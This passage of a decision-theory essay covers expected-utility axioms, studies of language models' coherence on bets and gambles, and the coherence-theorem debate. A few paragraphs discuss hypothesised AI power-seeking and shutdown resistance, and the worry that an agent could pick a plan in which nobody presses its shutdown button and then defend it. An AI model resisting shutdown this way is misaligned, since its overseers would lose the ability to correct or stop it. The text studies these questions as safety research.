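The proof takes the two advantages of expected return as requirements. First, the best action in one branch must not depend on the other branches, which gives the independence axiom. With continuity, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that the agent maximises expected utility. Second, the best action must not depend on rewards already earned, so adding a sum c to every outcome can't change any preference. Utility functions that represent the same preferences differ only in their zero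 and unit, so u(x + c) must equal a × u(x) + b for some numbers a and b that depend on c. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this for every c.

This result is about algorithms and doesn't show that other risk attitudes are irrational. For example, it excludes the square-root agent, which satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but has to keep a running total of its rewards. Working backwards with another objective fails in some problems, but not necessarily in all. If the agent discounts later rewards, even exponential utility loses the property. An algorithm can still optimise it, but only by changing the utility function from step to step, so the best action in a given state may depend on the time step.

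An earlier theorem reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning algorithms. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, study rules that assign a certainty equivalent to every bounded gamble, in a model where new random information arrives at each step. They make two main demands:

- Law invariance: two gambles that give the same outcomes the same probabilities have the same value.
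- Time consistency: at any later time, one can replace what lies ahead by its certainty equivalent at that time without changing the value at the start. That later certainty equivalent depends only on what is still possible.

An agent meets these demands, along with some technical conditions such as continuity and always preferring more money, if and only if it maximises expected utility for some continuous, increasing utility function. This result is close to Hammond's theorem. Law invariance corresponds to reduction, and time consistency combines separability with following through on plans.

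Time consistency alone does not single out exponential utility, although people often cite Kupper and Schachermayer for that claim. Their result also assumes cash invariance, which means that a sure extra dollar always adds exactly one dollar to a gamble's value, and it requires that no possible loss be ignored, however unlikely. The only measures that meet all these conditions are the exponential ones and two limiting cases, the expected value and the worst case. Cash invariance is natural for a bank that wants to know how much capital would make a position acceptable, but an agent that grows bolder as it gets richer has no reason to accept it.

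The coefficient of risk aversion must also stay the same over time, a condition that *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) examines. If α fell from 0.01 to 0.005 after the coin landed heads, the CARA agent would value the ticket at $43.81 and abandon its plan to take the $40.

Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough for the exponential result, and that it depends heavily on law invariance. If a measure can also depend on when information arrives, a much larger family is time-consistent, consisting of all the nested measures whose single steps depend only on the probabilities at that step. A designer who wants a cautious planner but won't accept exponential utility or expected value must therefore build an agent that remembers more than its present state, cares when it learns things, or sometimes abandons its plans.

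Exponential planning alone may give most of the benefit of CVaR. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) computes the best policies for all values of the exponential coefficient and uses them to approximate the best results for CVaR and for the chance of missing a target. This approach finds the right answer in the coin problem. The exponential agent plans to take the ticket if α is below about 0.0082 and the $40 if it is above, so the computed policies include both plans, and the designer can pick the one whose worst half averages $50.

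## How coherent are the choices of today's language models?

The designer of a planning algorithm decides what it maximises, but nobody writes down a utility function for a language model, so researchers have to infer how it values gambles from its answers. They can check whether the probabilities it states are consistent with each other, test whether its choices obey the axioms of expected utility theory, or measure how much money a trader can take from it over a series of trades.

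An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. The example agent would say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so its stated probabilities are coherent. It still violates independence, and whether it loses money depends on how it plans.

### Stated probabilities

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected 365,100 probability estimates about stock returns from 15 models. Each prompt gave a stock's daily returns over the past 60 trading days. In the basic version, the model estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. Four ranges can be combined into 14 different events. They asked each question in a separate session, as would happen if the questions came from different users.

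Andrews and Sarkar treated every stated probability as a price at which the model would both buy and sell bets. They used linear programming, a standard method for optimising within fixed limits, to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. By de Finetti's theorem, this profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In one case, a model gave a small fall a 40% chance, a small rise 38.33%, and a small move in either direction 81.67%. The third figure should equal the sum of the first two, which is only 78.33%. A trader can exploit the gap with tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, priced at the model's probabilities. For each dollar staked, the trader buys a third of a ticket on the fall and a third on the rise, and sells a third of a ticket on "either". The payoffs cancel, so the trader keeps 1.11 cents whatever happens. Any coherent set of probabilities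 must also differ from at least one of the model's three answers by at least 1.11 percentage points.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

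In a closer study of GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times. The model gave the same answer every time to 95% of the questions, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. Its answers were less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Adding questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the trader's guaranteed profit by 0.24 cents per dollar. Extra questions also give the trader more bets to combine, so they compared sets with equal numbers of questions. The more closely linked sets still gave a profit 0.1 cents higher for questions about two stocks and 0.21 cents higher for questions about two days.

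Irrelevant remarks had larger effects. The researchers added notes from the user to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and from one in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%. A relevant news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent.

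Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. So the model can produce a consistent set of probabilities when it sees all the events together, much as a rank-dependent agent avoids a Dutch book by valuing its bets together. But a trader who asked about the events in separate sessions could still get inconsistent prices. The models never traded, so the profits measure incoherence, not losses. The experiments with different prompts cover only one model and one subject.

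Simpler checks can miss this problem. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests whether models ever judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made this mistake in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. The incoherent stock forecasts above would pass such a check, because the model gave "either" a higher probability than the fall alone or the rise alone.

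A trader can also profit if a model gives the same claim different probabilities when the wording or format of the question changes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their answers were close to coherent within one format, but a trader could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked by betting across formats or on a claim and its negation.

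Dragonevskiy argues that the way models learn makes it hard for them to avoid giving the same claim different probabilities in different writing styles. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and 60% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 40% of those who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a 60% chance in a formal context and a 40% chance in an informal one. If a ticket pays $100 when the claim is true, a trader can buy one from the model for $40 by writing informally, sell it back for $60 by writing formally, and keep $20 whether or not the claim is true. More training data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts correctly what each kind of writer would write.

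A model whose probabilities change with the wording has the fault that Armendt called divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving one thing two values at once. An agent can have rank-dependent preferences without this fault. Evidence of the fault is therefore a reason to think that a trader could exploit the model, but not evidence that the model violates independence.

### Choices between gambles

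*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

- Completeness: the model chooses between two options twice, with the order reversed the second time. It should make the same choice both times.
- Transitivity: the model compares each pair among three options. Its choices should not form a cycle.
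- Continuity: the model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It should switch only once.
- Independence: the model compares two lotteries, and then compares them again after the researchers have mixed each with the same third lottery. Its preference should not reverse.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that didn't. When the researchers told a model to pretend to feel fear, anger or another emotion, compliance fell slightly.

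The result on independence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts for that test told the model to maximise its monetary gain. The test therefore measured whether the model could apply a given goal consistently, not whether its own preferences satisfied the axiom. The sample question also offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, so any agent that prefers more money takes the first. The example agent makes the Allais choices, yet it would pass, because it values the two gambles at $18.98 and $14.49.

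Tak and colleagues also tested the model without giving it a goal, which provides better evidence of its own attitude to risk. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to choose between a sure sum and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower than the sure sum. With reasoning switched on, it nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. The curve that best fitted its treatment of probabilities was close to r(p) = p, and an agent with that function satisfies independence. However, the chances of winning in these gambles ran only from 30% to 70%, so the tests did not cover the step from 99% to certainty, on which the example agent's Allais choices depend.

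The same model almost always preferred to bet on an urn with known proportions of colours rather than one with unknown proportions. Ellsberg's choices conflict with expected utility only if the agent prefers the known urn whichever colour wins, but in this test only red won, and both urns offered the same prize. An expected-utility maximiser could choose the known urn because it suspected that the other held fewer red balls, or could always break ties that way.

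In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. They never preferred a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. Their other results were much worse. The table gives scores for five of the models, where 1 is perfect.

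| Model | Transitivity | Treating identical options equally | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly preferred one of the two letters. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this in the other tests by asking each question again with the options swapped and combining the results.

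Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns adding options to a menu, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom concerns mixing gambles. If a model is twice as likely to choose portfolio A as portfolio B, adding a third portfolio that is worse than both should not change that ratio. A score of 0.3 corresponds to a more than fivefold change in the ratio. The example agent violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom, but adding a gamble to the menu never changes how it ranks the others, because it gives every gamble a single number.

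Buchanan and Foster assumed that axiom rather than testing it, because they estimated each model's risk aversion by fitting an expected-utility formula to its choices. All 12 models came out as risk-averse, to different degrees. According to the estimates, Qwen 3 (8B) would accept a rise in standard deviation from 10% to 25% to increase its expected return from 5% to 8%, while Ministral 3 (8B) would refuse. The formula fitted the open models' choices well, which suggests that these models respond to risk in an orderly way. That doesn't rule out other theories, since a rank-dependent formula might fit equally well.

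An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), likewise found that ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 mostly satisfied transitivity. The violations occurred only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

### Preferences that should move together

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked large language models to choose between many pairs of statements describing outcomes, and found that a utility function fitted the choices. They argued that such models have coherent values, which become more coherent as models grow. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and tested whether the preferences still made sense when the statements changed.

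They took 100 of the statements and wrote six variations of each, giving seven versions that ran from least to most desirable. They compared each version 20 times with each of 30 other statements. If a model values the feature that varies, it should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

On average, only 59.5% of the series satisfied this condition throughout. But when the models compared two versions of one statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model could prefer one version to another and still choose it less often than the other when each was compared with a third statement. The table gives the percentage of series without a reversal for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

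| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped five of the six, as it did in the tests by Tak and colleagues. Size didn't help consistently, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both modes.

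In these percentages, a single small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, even if the model's choices mostly move in the right direction, as they usually did. But a model whose choices don't change across the versions passes, because they never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also unusually flat results, so part of its score may come from a weak response to the variations. The results are still good evidence against the claim that models' preferences are fully coherent. They aren't evidence for or against independence, because the options were plain statements, not lotteries.

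### What an Allais pattern would show

Suppose a researcher offers a model two choices. The first is between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The second is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, which is the first choice with every chance of winning divided by four. Many people take the certain $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, which is another version of the Allais pattern. If a model did the same, researchers would usually conclude that it violates independence, but there are other explanations.

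A model that makes the Allais choices might have incomplete preferences. If an agent can't compare two options but has to choose, its choice doesn't reveal a preference. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the Allais choices this way without giving up independence. The model might also distinguish outcomes that the researcher treats as the same. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defines outcomes to include what the agent would have received if it had chosen differently, and the Allais choices then satisfy independence.

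Random errors can produce the pattern too. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that the usual test is biased against expected utility theory if choices are partly random. For example, suppose an agent calculates expected utilities correctly but sometimes picks the worse option by mistake, and chooses the better one with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d))

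where d is the difference in expected utility. If the sure $3,000 is better by 2 in the first pair, the 25% chance of $3,000 is better by only 0.5 in the second, because every chance is a quarter of what it was. The agent takes the safer option 88% of the time in the first pair and 62% of the time in the second. It therefore makes the Allais choices in 33% of cases and the opposite pair of choices in only 7%. A researcher who asked each question once could mistake this difference for a systematic violation. Asking many times would reveal that the agent usually takes the safer option in both pairs.

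Even a real violation may be small. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) considers a standard theory of how people choose that predicts the Allais pattern. Shifting the probabilities in the mixtures by 0.02 is enough to make the theory's predictions for these choices consistent with independence. A model that slightly misjudged the stated probabilities could therefore appear to reject independence.

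Helzner estimates how noisy an agent's choices are separately from what it believes and wants. The estimate is a single number, which is zero if the agent chooses at random and grows without limit as the agent comes closer to always maximising expected utility. He tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns, and varied the setting that controls how random a model's output is. He found an effect of this setting in two of the four combinations of model and task. In simulations with realistic numbers of choices, the method estimated the noise well but revealed little about the agent's beliefs and utilities.

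The wording of a prompt can affect a model's choices in a perfectly repeatable way, so repeatable choices don't necessarily reflect a stable preference. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept in return for an inconvenience to the user, such as a delay. Changing the language of the prompt sometimes raised the amount by a factor of up to 100. In the tests by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B stopped gambling altogether when the prompt told it to act as if it felt mild fear. An Olmo 3 model chose between known and unknown urns mostly by the order in which the prompt listed them, which made it seem neutral between the two.

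A convincing test of the independence axiom would therefore have to repeat each question, reorder the options, vary the wording, and leave the model free to choose its own goal. It would also have to include probabilities close to 0% and 100%.

### Money lost over a series of trades

None of these experiments measures what a model has left after repeated trades. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper observed in 2025 that a trader could build Dutch books from language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences. They proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards. How much a model would lose depends on whether it would accept each trade when offered.

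People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, but Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's average selling price was below its average buying price. If it traded at those prices, someone could exploit it by repeatedly selling it an object and buying it back for less. The example agent is protected from this because its buying price is lower than its selling price. However, Qwen3-4B gave its prices in answer to separate questions, and it might refuse to sell at a loss if it could see what it had just paid.

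In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that no language model can be free of such weaknesses, because a model selects its answer by how likely the words are to come next. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 40% chance when asked whether A is true, 40% when asked about B, and 80% when asked about "A or B". These probabilities could all be correct, but if the model always gives the most likely answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". Goldstein argues that the same mechanism leads to incoherent forecasts and cyclic preferences, because the most likely description of an action may not describe the action with the highest expected value.

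His argument assumes that the model's probabilities for words consistently reflect what the words mean, and that the model remains uncertain about claims of likelihood and preference. It also applies mainly to questions asked in separate conversations, since a model can take account of its earlier answers in the same conversation. In practice, the cycles may be too rare for a trader to make much money from them. Four of Buchanan and Foster's 12 models had no cycles in the choices they faced.

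Researchers could test for exploitation directly with the two-stage Allais problem. They would tell a model about the draw and every later offer, check that it prefers B to A in a straight choice between them, and then let it trade. The fees it paid would show whether it was naive, sophisticated or resolute. The result might depend on whether the draw and all the offers took place in one conversation, since even a resolute model needs a record of the draw to turn down B.

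### Training against violations

Andrews proposes measuring models' incoherence and also training them to reduce it. Developers would generate artificial choice problems, collect a model's answers, calculate how far they are from satisfying a set of axioms, and train the model to reduce that distance. They wouldn't need to know the right answers, since the test only compares a model's answers with one another. If the distance is zero, some set of beliefs or some utility function explains all the answers collected, so no further test of the same answers could find a violation.

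Andrews describes three penalties. One is the guaranteed profit that he and Sarkar measured. Another applies to spending. Suppose that apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and a model spends $10 on four apples and two oranges. When the prices are reversed, it spends $10 on two apples and four oranges. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so no utility function for which more fruit is better can explain both purchases. The penalty is based on how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradiction, which here is to 80%. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 scored above 99.7% on average on this measure in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, though the choices were simple and involved only two goods.

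The remaining penalty is the only one of the three that tests expected utility. The model divides a budget between assets that pay off in different circumstances, and the penalty is zero if some set of probabilities and some concave utility function explain its choices. Andrews knows of no study that has applied such a test to language models. He warns that the test would penalise aversion to unknown probabilities, which some people might want in an AI system, and suggests that developers could use weaker axioms instead.

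The order and wording of the questions would matter in training too. Andrews would give the model several descriptions of the same problem and count any differences between its answers as violations. He would compare answers only within a single assigned role, such as weather forecaster, because he doubts that a model should have to be consistent across roles.

Dragonevskiy has tried a similar method on small models, using a simulated trader that looks for profitable bets against the model's answers. Training cut the profit from bets on a claim and its negation by a factor of about 100. But half of the first runs ended with uninformative answers. A model can avoid losing these bets by giving every claim a 50% chance, because each claim and its negation then add up to 100%. Adding a reward for accuracy on claims with known answers solved this problem. That reward alone cut the profit from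 these bets by a factor of about 2.4, so most of the improvement came from training against the trader. Dragonevskiy also found that a model with 7 billion parameters sometimes looked coherent only because it was almost certain of nearly everything.

Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was almost coherent when it received all the questions together. They therefore suggest another approach, in which developers reward a model for the consistency of a whole group of answers. This might teach it to take related questions into account even when a user asks only one.

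None of these methods addresses whether a model's beliefs are true or its aims are good. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still have false beliefs and terrible aims. If a model has a harmful aim, removing its inconsistencies could make it pursue that aim more reliably.

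## Will the threat of exploitation turn advanced AI agents into expected-utility maximisers?

Some researchers expect highly capable AI agents to come to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory even if nobody trains them to, because an agent that violates the axioms needlessly loses things it values. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in later essays. In one of these, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular among academics. The threat of exploitation is supposed to give the AI a better reason to maximise expected utility.

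In its simplest form, the argument is this:

- An agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy. In other words, some other available strategy would have left it better off in a way it cares about and worse off in none.
- Sufficiently capable AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
- Therefore, sufficiently capable AI agents will behave like expected-utility maximisers.

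People who accept this often add that such agents would seek power and resist shutdown. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that any such prediction needs a further premise, that we can infer something useful about what an agent will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility. He rejects that premise and the other two.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

Supporters of the argument often say that "coherence theorems" prove its first premise, but Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no such theorems. He found that most of the results people cite don't concern losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like a similar one by Savage, only describes which preferences maximise expected utility. The Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity in his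 own derivation.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. It concerns an agent that doesn't know which of several states the world is in. One policy dominates another if it does better in some state and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that capable agents will have them.

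The example agent's preferences are complete and transitive, but the theorem doesn't rule it out either. Suppose an agent can stake $1 on heads, stake $1 on tails, or pass on a coin toss, and a correct bet returns $3, including the stake. Neither bet dominates passing, since either could lose $1. Yet passing is not the best choice at any probability of heads, because one of the bets always has an expected gain of at least 50 cents. The theorem handles such cases by letting the agent choose at random. If the agent tosses a second, fair coin to decide which bet to make, it gains 50 cents on average however the first coin lands, so this policy counts as dominating passing.

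That verdict depends on valuing the agent's own coin toss at its average result, which already assumes expected utility for known chances. The example agent values an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1 at −25 cents, as in Samuelson's case. In both states it would rather pass than take that chance, so the random policy is no improvement by its own standards. If it could split its dollar between the two bets, it would do so, because it would gain 50 cents for certain.

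The essay *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* proposes using a theorem from finance to complete the Dutch book argument. Under this theorem, either some combination of assets yields a riskless profit, or each asset's price is a weighted sum of what it pays in each outcome. Like de Finetti's theorem, it applies to prices at which someone will trade any combination of assets. An agent that instead prices each bundle as a whole can avoid a sure loss without using a weighted sum.

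### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that Thornley had confused representation theorems with coherence theorems, and that the missing assumptions were easy to supply. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny for each trade around the circle. If an agent can't compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a circle, since the agent has no reason to object. Yudkowsky concluded that these two money pumps and the complete class theorem make a coherence theorem.

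Thornley answered that the money pump only rules out cyclic preferences, while transitivity requires more. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but be unable to compare A with C. Its preferences are intransitive but contain no cycle. One commenter suggested a pump for this agent. The agent chooses between A and C, and if it takes C, it is offered a swap to B for a penny and then a swap to A for another. But if the agent knows about these offers in advance, it can see that taking C would leave it with A minus two pennies, so it takes A at the start.

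The trader does better if the agent is indifferent between A and C. The agent will pay $1 to swap C for B and $1 to swap B for A, then accept $1 to swap A for C, so it ends up with C again and $1 poorer. Thornley agreed that this pump rules out one kind of intransitive preference.

Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that doesn't maximise expected utility and still avoids dominated strategies. Thornley gave only an outline of one, but another participant described an agent that collects apples and bananas and prefers one stock of fruit to another only if it contains more of one kind and no less of the other. This agent could be very good at getting fruit, but it can't rank ten apples and five bananas against five apples and ten bananas. To avoid losses, it also needs a rule that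 accounts for its past choices.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth disagrees with parts of Thornley's case but concedes that none of the classic theorems starts from the premise that an agent is powerful. He says someone would have to define a powerful agent mathematically before proving that powerful agents maximise expected utility.

### Agents that can't compare two options

Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. In one of Thornley's examples, someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot once it has an extra dollar in it. In another, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom rules out.

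In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps. Suppose the agent owns the egg. A trader offers to swap it for the album, and the agent may accept, because it doesn't prefer the egg. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and $1. The agent may accept this too, since a dollar is too little to create a preference. If it accepts both trades, it has paid $1 for an egg it already owned.

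The example agent's preferences force it to pay $5,000 in the pump for agents with foresight, but the owner of the egg is free to refuse either trade. Thornley proposes that the owner never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it may keep the album, but it may not pay a fee to get the egg back.

Thornley also shows that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen that turning down A could only lead to something worse, and it would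 have kept A.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a formal rule. At each choice, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable given its preferences, sets aside any that were worse than another plan at an earlier point, and may pick any of the rest. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a dominated plan, even if it reconsiders its plans at every step. For agents that reconsider, Petersen assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The result holds without that assumption for agents that follow the rule and use backward induction. Backward induction alone doesn't always protect an agent with gaps in its preferences.

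These results don't help the example agent, which has no gaps. For gambles, Petersen assumes that an agent uses a set of expected-utility calculations and prefers one gamble to another only when all the calculations agree. Such an agent violates completeness but doesn't have Allais preferences, although it might make the Allais choices arbitrarily. The example agent can protect itself only by keeping to its plans.

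### Is the rule a way of keeping to a plan?

The rule makes an agent's choice depend on options that are no longer available. An agent that gave up the egg must keep the album, while an agent that never owned the egg may take either the album or the egg with a $1 fee. This violates separability, as resolute choice does, and requires the agent to remember what it turned down. If the agent forgot about the egg, the trader could charge it again.

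But the rule is much less demanding. Gustafsson's dilemma for resolute agents doesn't arise, because an agent with a gap has no preference between the album and the cheaper egg. The agent only has to keep to its plan when it doesn't prefer to deviate. This weaker form of resoluteness didn't protect the example agent, but it is enough to protect an agent with a gap.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the agent in effect picks a set of complete preferences at the start and acts on them from then on. Petersen replies that the agent could have chosen any of several plans, and that its choice doesn't reveal a preference. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but the next time it might walk towards the water.

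Petersen accepts that something like Wentworth's worry can come true when new options appear that the agent had never considered. If it gave up the egg for the album and was then unexpectedly offered the egg back for a fee, it would have to keep the album, although it can't rank the two options. He proves a limit on this effect for cases where chance plays no part. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Then at least one option from each group remains open to an arbitrary choice, however many decisions the agent makes.

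This dispute matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to keep AI agents under control. An agent with no preference between being shut down sooner and later would have no reason to spend resources to influence the timing. Wentworth worries that the agent would arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then defend that plan. Petersen agrees that gaps alone wouldn't prevent this, but says that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements that are meant to.

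Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model how an AI agent behaves. But he rejects the claim that all agents who don't maximise expected utility are exploitable, because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but always prefers B to a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of C, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. That may seem excessive, but the agent gets a lower chance of C in return.

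Bales imagines an AI system that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler might offer to prevent such suffering for £100. The system would have to consider whether the swindler is lying and whether £100 could do more good elsewhere, so it might well refuse.

### What competition does to an exploiter

Even an agent that is exploitable in principle may rarely lose anything. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who values an apple at $10 million because they think eating one will save their life. In a competitive market, they pay the same price as everyone else. A farmer can overcharge them only if they think the apples must come from that farm, and the farmer knows it.

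Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this point for consumers whose preferences change over time. In a competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand at the going prices, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. This holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, even if they are wrong.

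In Laibson's worked example, a consumer has 3 units of food for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. They value each day's food at the logarithm of its amount, and they always give each future day half as much weight as the present one. On day 1, they want equal amounts for days 2 and 3. On day 2, they will want twice as much for that day as for day 3, but they don't foresee this.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
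|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One trader, after the first deal | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| One trader, after the second deal | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Competing traders, after the first deal | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Competing traders, after the second deal | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A trader without rivals offers deals that the consumer only just accepts, and gains about a third of a unit in total. Competing traders offer better terms, and the consumer ends up with the 6 units they started with. A consumer who predicted their own change of mind would also keep all 6 units, even with a single trader.

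Competition prevents sure losses, but it doesn't guarantee good results. If the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, competitive trading again leads to 3, 2 and 1. The total hasn't changed, but on each of the three days the consumer prefers the starting point to the result. This happens even if the consumer predicts every trade.

The protection also has conditions. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that when trading is costly, Dutch books become plausible again for agents who mispredict their own behaviour. The theorem applies to a market in equilibrium, but *Non-Existence of Competitive Equilibria with Dynamically Inconsistent Preferences* (Gabrieli and Ghosal, 2009) shows that even a simple three-period economy may have no equilibrium. Finally, the theorem requires preferences that add up separate contributions from different times, though *Changing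 Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition.

The theorem doesn't cover the example agent, whose unusual preferences are about chances, but competition would help it too. In the Allais pump, a trader charges the agent $5,000 to replace the risky plan with the safe one. The risky plan pays $390,000 more on average, so traders who care only about average payouts would compete to make that swap and would pay the agent up to $390,000 for it. If the agent then reached the choice point, getting B back would cost about $3.5 million, which it wouldn't pay.

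In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, Nau and McCardle (1991) argue that individuals seem to optimise because they adapt to a market that offers no riskless profits. If so, an AI agent that trades at market prices might look like an expected-utility maximiser in those trades, whatever its own attitude to gambles.

### What an exploiter needs to know

A trader who wants to exploit an agent repeatedly therefore has to keep rivals away. Bales adds that the trader must know the agent's preferences and have access to the relevant goods. For example, nobody can profit from an agent's exploitable preferences about a rare mineral without a supply of the mineral.

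Rabinowicz (2006) points out in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* that the trader doesn't need to know more about the world than the agent does. The trader may not even need to predict individual choices. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, study a trader who supplies a consumer with goods. Such a trader could supply the shopper in Andrews's example, who spends $10 on one basket of fruit and, when the prices are reversed, $10 on another. Each time, the trader sells the shopper the basket they want and buys the other one for $8. Afterwards, the trader has the same fruit as before and $4 more.

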